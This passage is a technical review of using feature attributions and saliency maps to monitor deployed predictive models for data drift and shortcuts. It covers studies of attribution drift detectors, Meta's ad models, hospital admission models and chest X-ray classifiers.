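Attributions can also change while the distribution of predictions stays the same. Suppose the model computes x₁ + x₂, and that x₁ used to range from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 1 to 2. If the two ranges swap, the attributions change but the distribution of predictions does not. The predictions can't shift without the attributions shifting too, because each case's attributions add up to its prediction minus a constant. In this sense, attributions are the more sensitive signal. But in this example the correct answer is still x₁ + x₂, so the model is still right, and an alert triggered by the change in attributions would be a false alarm for anyone monitoring for failures.

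Linear models are a point of apparent disagreement. Taly and Sato warn that attribution monitors can miss a changed correlation in a linear model, while Mougan and colleagues present a linear model in which the attributions do respond. The difference lies in how the software fills in a missing feature. If it fills in each feature separately, the attribution of x₁ in the model a·x₁ + b·x₂ is a·(x₁ − μ₁), where μ₁ is the average of x₁, and correlation plays no part. The alternative is to fill in x₂ with the value that x₁ would lead one to expect. With both features scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and with correlation ρ, the attribution becomes

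φ₁ = a·x₁ + ½·ρ·(b·x₁ − a·x₂)

which changes when ρ changes, as long as the software re-estimates ρ from the new data. The choice made almost no difference on real data. When Mougan and colleagues tried both versions on four prediction tasks from the US census, the detector's AUROC agreed to at least five decimal places.

Two larger experiments compared the detector with competing methods. In the first, the team raised the correlation between two artificial features step by step from 0 to 1. In the second, they trained models to predict income using data on white Americans, then added a growing share of people from an ethnic group absent from the training data. They measured the correlation between each method's signal and the size of the shift, with 1 being a perfect correlation.

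| Signal | Changing correlation | Unseen group (logistic regression / boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Shift detector | 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.98 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| nDCG of attributions | 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.81 |

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the old predictions would have to move to match the new ones. It doesn't use explanations, and it came within 0.03 of the explanation detector every time. Amazon's nDCG did worst on the unseen group, where it often levelled off once the group made up 20–40% of the data. The first experiment may have been unfair to the classifier trained on inputs. If that classifier was a logistic regression, like the explanation detector, it could not have detected a change in correlation that leaves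 every average the same.

These numbers measure how well each signal tracks the size of a shift, not how well it predicts that the model will fail. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't predict a loss of accuracy. But a short early version of their paper, also titled *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022), had proposed explanation shifts as a better indicator of changes in predictive performance than the usual measures.

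The detector is more convincing as a diagnostic tool. The team trained an income model on Californians in 2014 and applied it to other places in 2018. Californians in 2018 most resembled the original data and Puerto Ricans least, and the detector's weights pointed to place of birth as the main reason. The result also depends on the model, as it should. The shift was clear in more complex models but barely showed up in decision trees only one or two levels deep.

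### A failure that leaves the attributions unchanged

Taly and Sato themselves give the clearest example of what attribution monitoring can't do. In their example, a model has to predict x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. In the training data x₂ is always 0, so the correct answer always equals x₁, and the model learns to output x₁. After deployment, x₂ is always 1.

| Period | x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer | Model's output | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
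|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Live | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Live | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both values of x₁ are equally common throughout, accuracy falls from 100% to 0% while the attributions stay exactly as they were. (The table takes a reference case in which both features are 0.)

No statistic computed from the attributions could distinguish the two periods. The model ignores x₂, so the attribution of x₂ is always zero and the attribution of x₁ depends only on x₁. A mean, a ranking and a trained classifier would therefore all receive identical data from both periods. This problem is fairly common beyond this simple example, because a model can't learn anything from a feature that never varied in training and so is likely to ignore it.

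An input monitor would immediately detect that x₂ had changed, but it couldn't show whether the change was harmful. If the correct answer were x₁ instead, the inputs, outputs and attributions would be the same, but the model would always be right rather than always wrong. Only ground-truth labels, or prior knowledge of how x₂ affects the answer, can distinguish the two cases, which is a good reason to log features that the model doesn't use.

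The same example produces a false alarm if every live input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The mean absolute attribution of x₁ doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the average prediction doubles too, but every prediction is correct.

### Whether attributions change before a failure

Between these extremes, it is an empirical question how often attributions change when a model fails, and whether they change before the failure. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested whether the most important features by SHAP value stayed the same when they disturbed a model's inputs with random noise. They used four real datasets and one artificial one, with two kinds of tree-based model.

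A model's most important features often stayed the same even when the model got much worse. On the artificial data, noise cut a random forest's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85, but its top five features stayed in the same order and nine of its top ten remained in the top ten. A classifier that compared the inputs directly detected the drift.

The team also altered the age and race columns in the data on criminal defendants that the model used to predict reoffending. The false positive rate (the share of people wrongly predicted to reoffend) rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group, while overall accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each. The SHAP explanations stayed largely stable, and age was not among the top five features before or after the change.

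In other cases, stable explanations correctly reflected stable performance. On a survey of household spending, the input classifier raised an alarm for every batch of noisy data, but the SHAP ranking barely changed and the model's AUROC stayed at 0.870. Investigating those alarms would have been a waste of time. Zafar and colleagues mostly compared rankings, which are a coarse measure, so comparing full distributions might have caught more of the real failures. They propose combining several monitors and raising an alarm if any one of them does. This combination raised an alarm in all 22 experiments they tabulate, but all 22 involved drift. They ran no tests on undisturbed data, and they acknowledge that false alarms could be a problem.

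In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) measured whether a model's explanations change before the model fails. Their models classify small networks of linked points, such as groups of connected payments. The explanation gives each link a weight, and the monitor tracks how much weight remains on the types of link that mattered at the start. The models produce prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers designed to contain the correct one 90% of the time. The study counted a model as failed once its sets no longer met that target.

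The argument that explanations can give early warning of failure depends on redundancy. Suppose a model can recognise a case from either of two patterns, A or B, and A gradually disappears. The predictions stay correct because B is still there, but the explanation changes as the model relies more on B. The model fails when B starts to disappear too, so the warning time is the period in which it can still rely on B.

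The experiments on artificial data, with 30 runs for each type of change, largely supported this. When the points that formed A gradually disappeared, the alarm came a median of 13 steps before the failure, where a step is one batch of 64 networks. When both patterns collapsed at once, the alarm came one step after the failure. A harmless change triggered no alarms. The timing depended heavily on redundancy, meaning whether a model could work well from B alone. In the 18 models that could, the alarm for disappearing points came a median of 29 steps before the failure. In the other 12, the alarms for gradual changes came a median of 3.5 steps after the failure.

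The monitor had two serious gaps. When links gradually rerouted through new points, its alarm came 14 steps late; adding a second explanation monitor gave 8.5 steps of warning. When random background links became more common, the models failed in all 30 runs. The original monitor raised no alarm in any of them, while the added monitor caught 29.

Simple input monitors warned at least as early. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it gave no false alarms on the harmless change. A monitor that compared how many links each point had then gave a median warning of 8 steps across the experiments, against 3 for the original explanation monitor. It also caught the failures from background links. The explanation monitor looked better on real Bitcoin transactions, where the researchers first removed well-connected transactions from the networks and then made illicit payments resemble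 legal ones. The explanation monitor warned 27 steps ahead, with no false alarms in 15 runs on unchanging data. The link-count monitor warned 32 steps ahead but raised false alarms in 2 of the 15 runs, at a default threshold not tuned for it.

The Bitcoin data also contained one real failure, after the sudden shutdown of a darknet market. None of the monitors that work without labels warned of it or reacted when it happened. Szandala and Raczkowski point out that early warning of a gradual, naturally occurring failure remains untested on this kind of data.

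### Models that keep retraining

Continuous retraining adds another difficulty, since a model's attributions can change simply because the model has changed. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at Meta, where advertising models learn constantly from what users click. If a broken feature makes the model overestimate an advert's appeal, the system shows the advert more often, users ignore it, and the model trains on the results. The broken feature then affects the outcomes and the model itself, as well as the inputs.

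Clicks arrive quickly, so Meta doesn't need explanations to notice that something is wrong. It divides the model's predicted clicks by the actual clicks and treats a ratio far from 1 as an anomaly. It then uses attributions to find the broken feature among thousands.

Engineers take up to 10,000 logged cases from the time of the anomaly and as many from the same hour on the previous day, which removes daily rhythms. They run both sets through one saved copy of the model that has trained on neither, so that any difference must come from the data. For each case, they replace one feature at a time with a fixed default value and record how far the prediction moves on a logarithmic scale. A feature's overall importance is

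importance = (share of cases with a non-zero effect) × (median size of the non-zero effects)

The engineers then rank the features by how much their importance has changed and give the top 30 to an expert. For a model with about 1,000 features, this takes roughly 20 million runs of the model.

Vishnampet and colleagues tested the method on 11 cases of corrupted features, ten of them simulated and one modelled on a real incident. The method's 30 top-ranked features included 15 of the 22 corrupted ones (68%), with at least one in every case. A method that needs less computation, which looks for changes in the correlation between each feature and the prediction, found 7 of 20 (35%) and found none in half of the cases it could handle. The features that the attribution method missed were mostly unimportant before they were corrupted. However, several of the simulated faults were missing or constant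 values, and the study does not compare the method with a simple check for those.

Tracking feature importance worked well in a case taken from a real incident. Two features arrived in a compressed code that had been corrupted, so their decoded values were about 30,000 times too large. Both had mattered little before, but the importance of one jumped from 0.003 to 0.63 and that of the other from 0.008 to 1.18, making them the model's two most important features. The engineers then added a layer that rescales such values to make the model more resistant to the same fault.

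Meta also tried running the calculation continuously as an alarm. Precision was low because broken features were hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in users' behaviour or in the model. The team kept the system running because engineers can find the cause of a known anomaly faster when the attributions are already computed.

A feature's influence can change because a particular group of cases has grown, so knowing the feature may still not be enough. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) applies the Shapley formula to groups instead of features. It uses a decision tree to divide the cases into readable groups, such as employed people who earn under $50,000. It then switches the group proportions from their old to their new values, one at a time and in every order, and records how the average prediction changes. In a model of Californian house prices, the average prediction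 was $60,400 higher in high-income areas than in low-income ones. More than half of the difference arose because more houses had over six rooms and fewer of those houses had more than one bedroom. Like SHAP, the method explains why predictions moved but does not show whether they are still right.

### Attribution monitoring as a product

Companies can buy attribution monitoring from Google or from Microsoft, whose Azure Machine Learning service includes attribution drift as a built-in signal. Amazon, however, closed SageMaker Model Monitor, which runs its nDCG check, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud consultancy, lists the same date for SageMaker Clarify, which computes the attributions. Existing customers can continue, but Amazon plans no new features for Model Monitor.

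Amazon hasn't given a specific reason for closing the monitoring service, and the closure covers the whole service, so it doesn't show what Amazon thinks of tracking attribution drift. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* directs customers to open-source tools that mainly test the distribution of each input and compute accuracy once labels arrive. One of the standard set-ups raises an alert when more than 30% of the features have drifted, regardless of how much the model relies on them. The guide lists attribution drift as a function the new tools support, but it gives instructions only for replacing the checks on data quality, accuracy and bias.

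## Feature tracking in hospital prediction models

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) used the arrival of COVID-19 in England, a large and well-dated shift, to test attribution monitoring. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, they built a model from past emergency department records at Southampton General Hospital. The model predicts at triage, when staff first assess how urgent a case is, whether the patient will go on to a ward or go home. A hospital might use such a model to plan its beds.

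### An emergency department in the first wave

The records cover 82,402 visits by adults between April 2019 and April 2020. The team trained boosted decision trees on 40,309 of the earlier visits, then tested them on the next 37,367 and on the 4,726 that followed the national lockdown of 23 March 2020. AUROC fell from 0.856 in the first test to 0.826 in the second.

The drop was statistically clear but small, and it came late. In the first weeks of March, the weekly figures were still within their margin of error. Average precision, another common measure, improved because many more patients needed a bed, which made a prediction of "admit" more likely to be right. But at a threshold that caught 75% of admissions, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of the patients who went home.

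Duckworth and colleagues computed SHAP values for every visit. They divided each absolute value by the visit's total, so that each visit's shares added up to 1, and averaged the shares by week. The raw values would have been hard to compare over time because they grew as the admission rate rose.

| Feature | Share of attribution | What had changed in the department |
|---|---|---|
| Respiration rate | Rose, then eased in April | Staff used vital signs to assess COVID-19 risk and recorded them more often |
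| Triage discriminator (extra detail about the complaint) | Rose, then eased in April | More entries for low oxygen and for chest pain on breathing |
| Mode of arrival | Rose and stayed high | Far fewer people walked in |
| Complaint, at registration and at triage | Fell | More vague entries such as "unwell adult" |

The change in the last row arose because the hospital's record system had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff entered a vague complaint and put the more informative symptoms in the discriminator field. The information the model used had moved from the complaint fields to the discriminator, which the small fall in AUROC could not show. A field's share can fall just because another field's share rises, even if its own effect hasn't changed, but here the raw SHAP values of the complaint fields fell too.

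The shares of several features shifted before AUROC clearly dropped, but by then simple weekly charts of admissions, walk-ins and recorded vital signs had also changed. Duckworth and colleagues argue that attributions have a clear advantage over input monitoring because they show how much a shift affects the model's predictions. They did not test this against an input monitor, and they had to count the entries in each field to explain why its share had moved. The study was retrospective, so nobody in the department could act on the shifts.

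Two of their other suggestions need more evidence. Respiration rate had an earlier peak in December 2019, which they link to the flu season, and they propose tracking its share as an early warning of outbreaks. One winter of data can't establish that this would work. They also propose that if accuracy falls while the SHAP shares stay stable, the cause must be concept shift, such as doctors admitting different patients when beds are short. The experiments by Zafar and colleagues count against this rule, because noise in the inputs alone sometimes lowered accuracy while the SHAP rankings barely changed. A hospital that followed the rule might question its doctors' decisions when the fault was in the data. Shares could be more sensitive than rankings, but nobody has shown that they are sensitive enough to support the rule.

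### When one variable takes over from another

The shift from the complaint fields to the discriminator illustrates a wider problem with medical records, where several variables often carry much the same information. Suppose a model adds 20 percentage points to a patient's risk if either field mentions breathlessness. If staff stop writing it in the complaint field and start writing it in the discriminator, the 20 points of attribution move from one feature to the other, even though the patients are as ill as before and their predicted risk is the same.

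Retraining can cause the same exchange even when record-keeping doesn't change. Urea and creatinine both build up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so they tend to rise together. In an invented linear model, the average patient has a risk of 10%, and one patient's urea and creatinine are both two standard deviations above average. As before, each attribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the average.

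| Model | Weight on urea | Weight on creatinine | Attribution of urea | Attribution of creatinine | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 22% |
| July, after retraining | 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 22% |

If the two measurements nearly always agree, both models fit the data about equally well, so small differences in the training data can determine which one the hospital gets. A monitor that tracked each feature separately would raise two alarms in July, even though this patient's risk has not changed.

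Adding the two attributions together would prevent those alarms, since the total is 12 both times. But in Southampton, a single total for the complaint fields and the discriminator could have hidden the most informative change in the data.

The exchange also leaves the July model much more vulnerable to faulty creatinine readings, even though the two models were equally accurate while the measurements agreed. If the laboratory adopts a new test that lowers every creatinine reading by one standard deviation, the January model's predictions fall by one percentage point and the July model's by five.

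### Dividing the error among the features

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg and colleagues, 2019) divides up the model's error among the features, whereas all the attributions so far divide up its prediction. The Shapley formula is the same, but v(S) is now the size of the model's error when only the features in S have this case's values. A feature with a negative attribution brought the prediction closer to the truth, and one with a positive attribution pushed it further away.

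Suppose a model predicts how long an operation will take. It starts from 120 minutes, adds 20 for a complex procedure, and subtracts 30 for room 6, which the hospital uses for quick cases. Room 13 has no effect on the prediction. A complex procedure in room 13 takes 140 minutes, but a software fault records the room as 6, so the model predicts 110 minutes.

| Features taken from this case | Predicted minutes | Error in minutes |
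|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 20 |
| Procedure only | 140 | 0 |
| Room only | 90 | 50 |
| Both | 110 | 30 |

Adding the procedure lowers the error by 20 minutes and adding the room raises it by 30, whichever is added first, so the attributions are −20 and +30. They sum to 10, the difference between the error with no features (20) and the error with both (30). The ordinary attributions, +20 for the procedure and −30 for the room, would look normal because room 6 always contributes −30.

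The calculation requires the correct answer for each case, so it can locate a fault only after the fault has affected some predictions. Staff know how long an operation took the same day, but the correct answers for the mammography system described earlier would take 39 months.

Lundberg and colleagues tried the method on records of hospital procedures. They trained a model on the first year of data, treated the next three years as a simulated deployment, and plotted each feature's contribution to the model's error over time. They describe two real problems and one that they planted.

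Two-thirds of the way through the data, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common software bug. The model's overall error did not reveal the problem, but the plot for room 6 changed when the swap began.

The researchers had not known about the other two problems. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the contribution of general anaesthesia to the error jumped because a temporary fault in the configuration of the electronic records had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures. The second problem developed slowly. Knowing that a patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, at first made the predictions more accurate, but the benefit shrank and eventually the feature made them worse. New technology and staffing had changed how long the procedure to treat the condition took.

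The atrial fibrillation case is a concept shift. Ordinary attributions divide the prediction among the features and can stay exactly the same through such a shift, as the XOR example showed, so dividing the error can reveal changes they miss. Because the change was gradual, an engineer watching the plot could have retrained the model before the feature became harmful.

The study compares feature tracking with the model's overall error, which is a weak baseline. A hospital that has the labels can also average the errors separately for each room and each diagnosis. In the invented example, a simple table of these averages would show operations listed under room 6 starting to overrun. Counting missing values, which requires no labels, should have revealed the blank anaesthesia field.

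The method must also assume that features are independent. It can therefore combine a heart procedure with a room where none are performed, and the share of an error attributed to one feature can shift to a related one, as it can when the method explains predictions. The work appeared in a journal the following year as *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020). It used old records, so it could not test whether staff would notice such a plot in time and act on it.

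### Clinical studies from 2025 and 2026

Five searches (three on PubMed Central, one on a preprint server and one on the wider web) found no clinical study from 2025 or 2026 that tracked attributions prospectively in a model in clinical use, but this is too small a search to show that none exists. Most of the studies they found compute SHAP values at a single point in time or compare them between periods afterwards.

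Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the impact of temporality on COVID-19 infection and mortality*, come closest to feature tracking. They trained separate models for 2020, 2021 and 2022 on COVID-19 records from the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, covering just over a million people. A random forest predicting infection in 2022 had an AUROC of 0.65 when trained on 2022 data and 0.58 when trained on 2020 data. For predicting death, the training year made almost no difference (0.94 either way).

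The feature rankings followed the same pattern. The most important feature for predicting infection was fever in 2020, age in 2021 and cough in 2022, while the same four features dominated the mortality model every year. Chen and colleagues think this is why the infection model got worse over time and the mortality model did not. Their explanation is plausible because new variants of the virus brought different symptoms, but it rests on only two prediction tasks. The rankings also offer no early warning, because they come from models trained on each year's labels. A 2020 model left in use would have kept its old weights, so its attributions might not have shown that the symptoms of infection had changed.

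Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur (2026) also used past data in *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning*. They trained a model of recovery from infectious disease on patients from 2022 and 2023, then checked its performance and the stability of its explanations on patients from 2024. They do not consider the model ready for clinical use.

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues in Perth (2026) took on the same task as the Southampton team over a much longer period. They trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.875 across those quarters, slightly better than the 0.860 in the training period. But its forecast of the hospital's daily bed needs, calculated by adding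 up patients' predicted risks, was off by an average of 7.4 beds, against 0.04 in the training period. Retraining every six months reduced the error to 4.0 beds.

The team monitored the inputs with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The PSI is a sum over the categories or ranges of a feature. If one complaint rose from 10% to 20% of visits and all the others together fell from 90% to 80%, the PSI would be about 0.08. By convention, a value above 0.25 is a large shift. The presenting complaint exceeded 0.25 in all but one of the 24 quarters, while the model's performance worsened mainly between 2020 and 2022. The input alarm was early, but it was on almost all the time, so it gave little indication of when to act. Attributions tracked by quarter might have shown when the drift in complaints started to affect the predictions, but Williams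 and colleagues pooled their SHAP values over all six years, so we can't tell from their study.

*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to predict which patients would miss an MRI appointment at a hospital in Zurich. The team ran it silently for 13 months on 5,882 new appointments, where its AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65 in validation. They had calculated SHAP values during development, but not for the new appointments. The most predictive value was "None Given" in the field for the appointment's reason. That entry made up 13–15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019 but later fell to 5–6%.

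One SHAP plot from development and a chart of the inputs were enough to suggest a cause. However, the drift may not explain the whole drop, because the model was validated on a random sample of appointments from the same years as the training data, which tends to overstate performance. McMahon and colleagues then used the model to choose patients for reminder calls. Of the patients on the call list, 21.9% missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% of similar patients who were not on it. The researchers recommend continuous monitoring in future.

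A monitor that also combines fixed importance scores with live inputs has led staff to make a repair. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a Mayo Clinic model that identifies inpatients who may need palliative care. Twice a week, an analyst checks a table of the model's 126 features, which lists how far each has drifted and how important it was in the original model. The team noticed a gradual fall in troponin tests, which measure damage to the heart. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the laboratory had switched to a new code that the model did not recognise. Staff fixed this by linking the new code to the old feature. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the period, so it is unclear whether they caught the fault before it affected patients' scores much.

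Fixed importance scores take less computation than daily SHAP values, but they go out of date. The two corrupted features at Meta would have ranked low because they had mattered little before the fault. Fixed scores can also point to the wrong cause. Kolla and colleagues used a similar method to choose which inputs to remove from the veterans' risk score. They removed inputs that had shifted by at least 0.1 standard deviations or had a strong effect in the original model, but this was unsuccessful.

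## Finding shortcuts in medical image models

Attribution drift can appear only after the data have started to change. An explanation could in principle give an earlier warning, before a model is used at a new hospital, by showing that the model relies on a shortcut. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes how a model could identify collapsed lungs by detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat them. Many training images of collapsed lungs also show a tube, which is easier to recognise than the collapse. A model that had learned to detect tubes would do well in testing, but it might miss new patients in an emergency department because they don't have a tube yet.

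An audit for such a shortcut has five steps:

1. Produce saliency maps for many images, including ones that the model classifies correctly.
2. Look for a pattern and turn it into a hypothesis, such as "the model responds to the tube".
3. Alter the cue and nothing else. Erase the tube from some images, add it to others, and record how far the output moves. Make changes of the same size elsewhere in the image as a control.
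4. Predict who will suffer. If the hypothesis is right, recall should be lower among untreated patients.
5. Test the prediction on labelled images from those patients.

Only the first two steps use explanations, and a radiologist who already suspected the tubes could start at the third.

### Pneumonia and the identity of the hospital

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

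The reason lay in how common pneumonia was. The label applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUROC of 0.861. This is easy to check. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, against 20% of the others, and the AUROC of a yes-or-no signal is

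(1 + recall − false alarm rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.92 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.86

A neural network that the team trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images.

When the team tested the pneumonia model on each training hospital separately, its AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so it performed no worse in Indiana than at either training hospital. The 0.931 was misleading because it partly measured the model's ability to tell the two hospitals apart.

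To confirm this, the team drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on the two training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
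| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did in internal tests and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the model was using the hospital as a shortcut.

Saliency maps played a small part in finding the shortcut. The team made these heatmaps for the network that identified hospitals, and they highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Painting over the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of an image's 49 heatmap squares were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The heatmaps also were not made from the pneumonia model, so they could not show which cues it used.

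The team found another cue by looking at the images themselves. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. A network correctly identified which of the two each of 6,254 images came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital can learn to use an image's source as a shortcut.

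### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many teams had taken positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model to find out what it had learned.

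One dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, many of them cropped from scientific papers, with 112,120 NIH images. The other combined two collections from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. The same drop occurred with simpler networks and when only images with visible signs of the disease counted as positive.

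The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the left–right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. As a second kind of explanation, the team trained a generative network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders.

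DeGrave and colleagues then tested the hypothesis by swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image. The model's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image, but fell only from above 99.9% to just under 99% for the positive image. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None changed the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only about four changed the negative image's score as much. Moving the shoulders of a negative image into its top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, raised the predicted odds more than 600-fold, but the probability remained below 1%, too low to change the diagnosis.

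The study also gives a reason not to rely on external tests alone. Networks could identify the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. A shortcut based on either could also work at the new hospitals, so an external test would not reveal it, but an altered image might.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their study supports a weaker claim, because they first measured the drop in AUROC and then used saliency maps to explain it. Zech and colleagues also started by measuring performance on outside data. Neither team used saliency maps to predict a failure at a hospital where nobody had tested the model, as an early warning would require.

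### Whether a map depends on the model

A heatmap can look convincing because it traces the outlines in the image, which are there whatever the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and made a new map at each stage. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change.

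They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images. If a map looked the same as one from a network trained on the correct labels, it could not be explaining any real link between images and labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Plain gradients measure how much the output responds to each pixel. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works on a coarse grid late in the network and highlights the squares whose contents raise the score. Guided Backprop, which follows only the positive signals back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

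The Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after the team had scrambled several blocks of layers, although the signs of the pixel values had become random. Anyone looking only at the map's brightness could have mistaken it for a real explanation. DeGrave and colleagues made their heatmaps with an extension of this method, so their marker-swapping experiment is stronger evidence than the heatmaps.

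*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) applied the scrambling test to eight methods on X-rays. Five failed it on images of collapsed lungs and two on images of pneumonia. All eight failed at least one of the study's tests, which also covered repeatability and the ability to locate disease.

However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the check depends on the task. Guided Backprop passed when a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. A hospital should therefore run the check on its own model and images. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model, and people can also deliberately manipulate explanations.

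### Saliency maps compared with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) measured how well saliency maps locate disease. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on test images, and three others marked the same images independently to provide a human benchmark. A map scored a hit if its brightest point fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods tested.

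Grad-CAM's hit rate, averaged over the ten findings, was 29% lower than the radiologists'. It was 66% lower for lung lesions, and the maps generally did worst on small or irregular shapes. The result for medical devices matters most for finding shortcuts, because a map like this could easily fail to reveal that a model relied on chest drains. The model detected devices very well (AUROC 0.97), but the map's brightest point landed on the device only 36% of the time.

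A miss occurs either because the map is wrong or because it correctly shows that the model used something other than the disease. An engineer cannot tell which from the benchmark or from a single heatmap.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested something closer to what a monitor needs. They trained two kinds of network on NIH images and applied them to images from NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding that a network reported, they calculated

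E = (share of the heat that falls on the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies)

If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the heat, E is 1.5. The hope was that E would be higher for correct findings than for false ones. The table uses AUROC to compare how well E and the model's confidence distinguish correct findings from false ones, for the network whose maps were more accurate. Confidence is the distance between the model's score and the decision threshold.

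| Test images | Heat on the chest (E) | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

E was no better than guessing at NIH and Stanford. It carried some information in Hanoi, but a detector that combined confidence with E still did 0.023 worse there than one without E. The team had tuned the detector at NIH, where findings with more concentrated heat were slightly more likely to be false after accounting for confidence. In Hanoi, such findings were more likely to be correct, so the detector adjusted its scores in the wrong direction.

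These maps had passed the scrambling test, so they depended on what the network had learned. They did not work as a warning of errors because the maps for false findings usually looked as plausible as those for correct ones. The evidence that leads a network to a false finding tends to be in the chest too. For this type of network, the values on the underlying map also add up to the model's score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, so the map can show where the evidence is but cannot serve as an independent check on the score.

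The study is strong evidence against using heatmaps to check individual predictions at a new hospital. It provides less evidence about using them in audits, because E measures only whether the heatmap highlights the chest. That area can also contain shortcuts, such as a chest drain or the cues that identified NIH images, which appeared almost everywhere in the image.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

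DeGrave and colleagues knew that their two sources differed, so they had good reason to look for a shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

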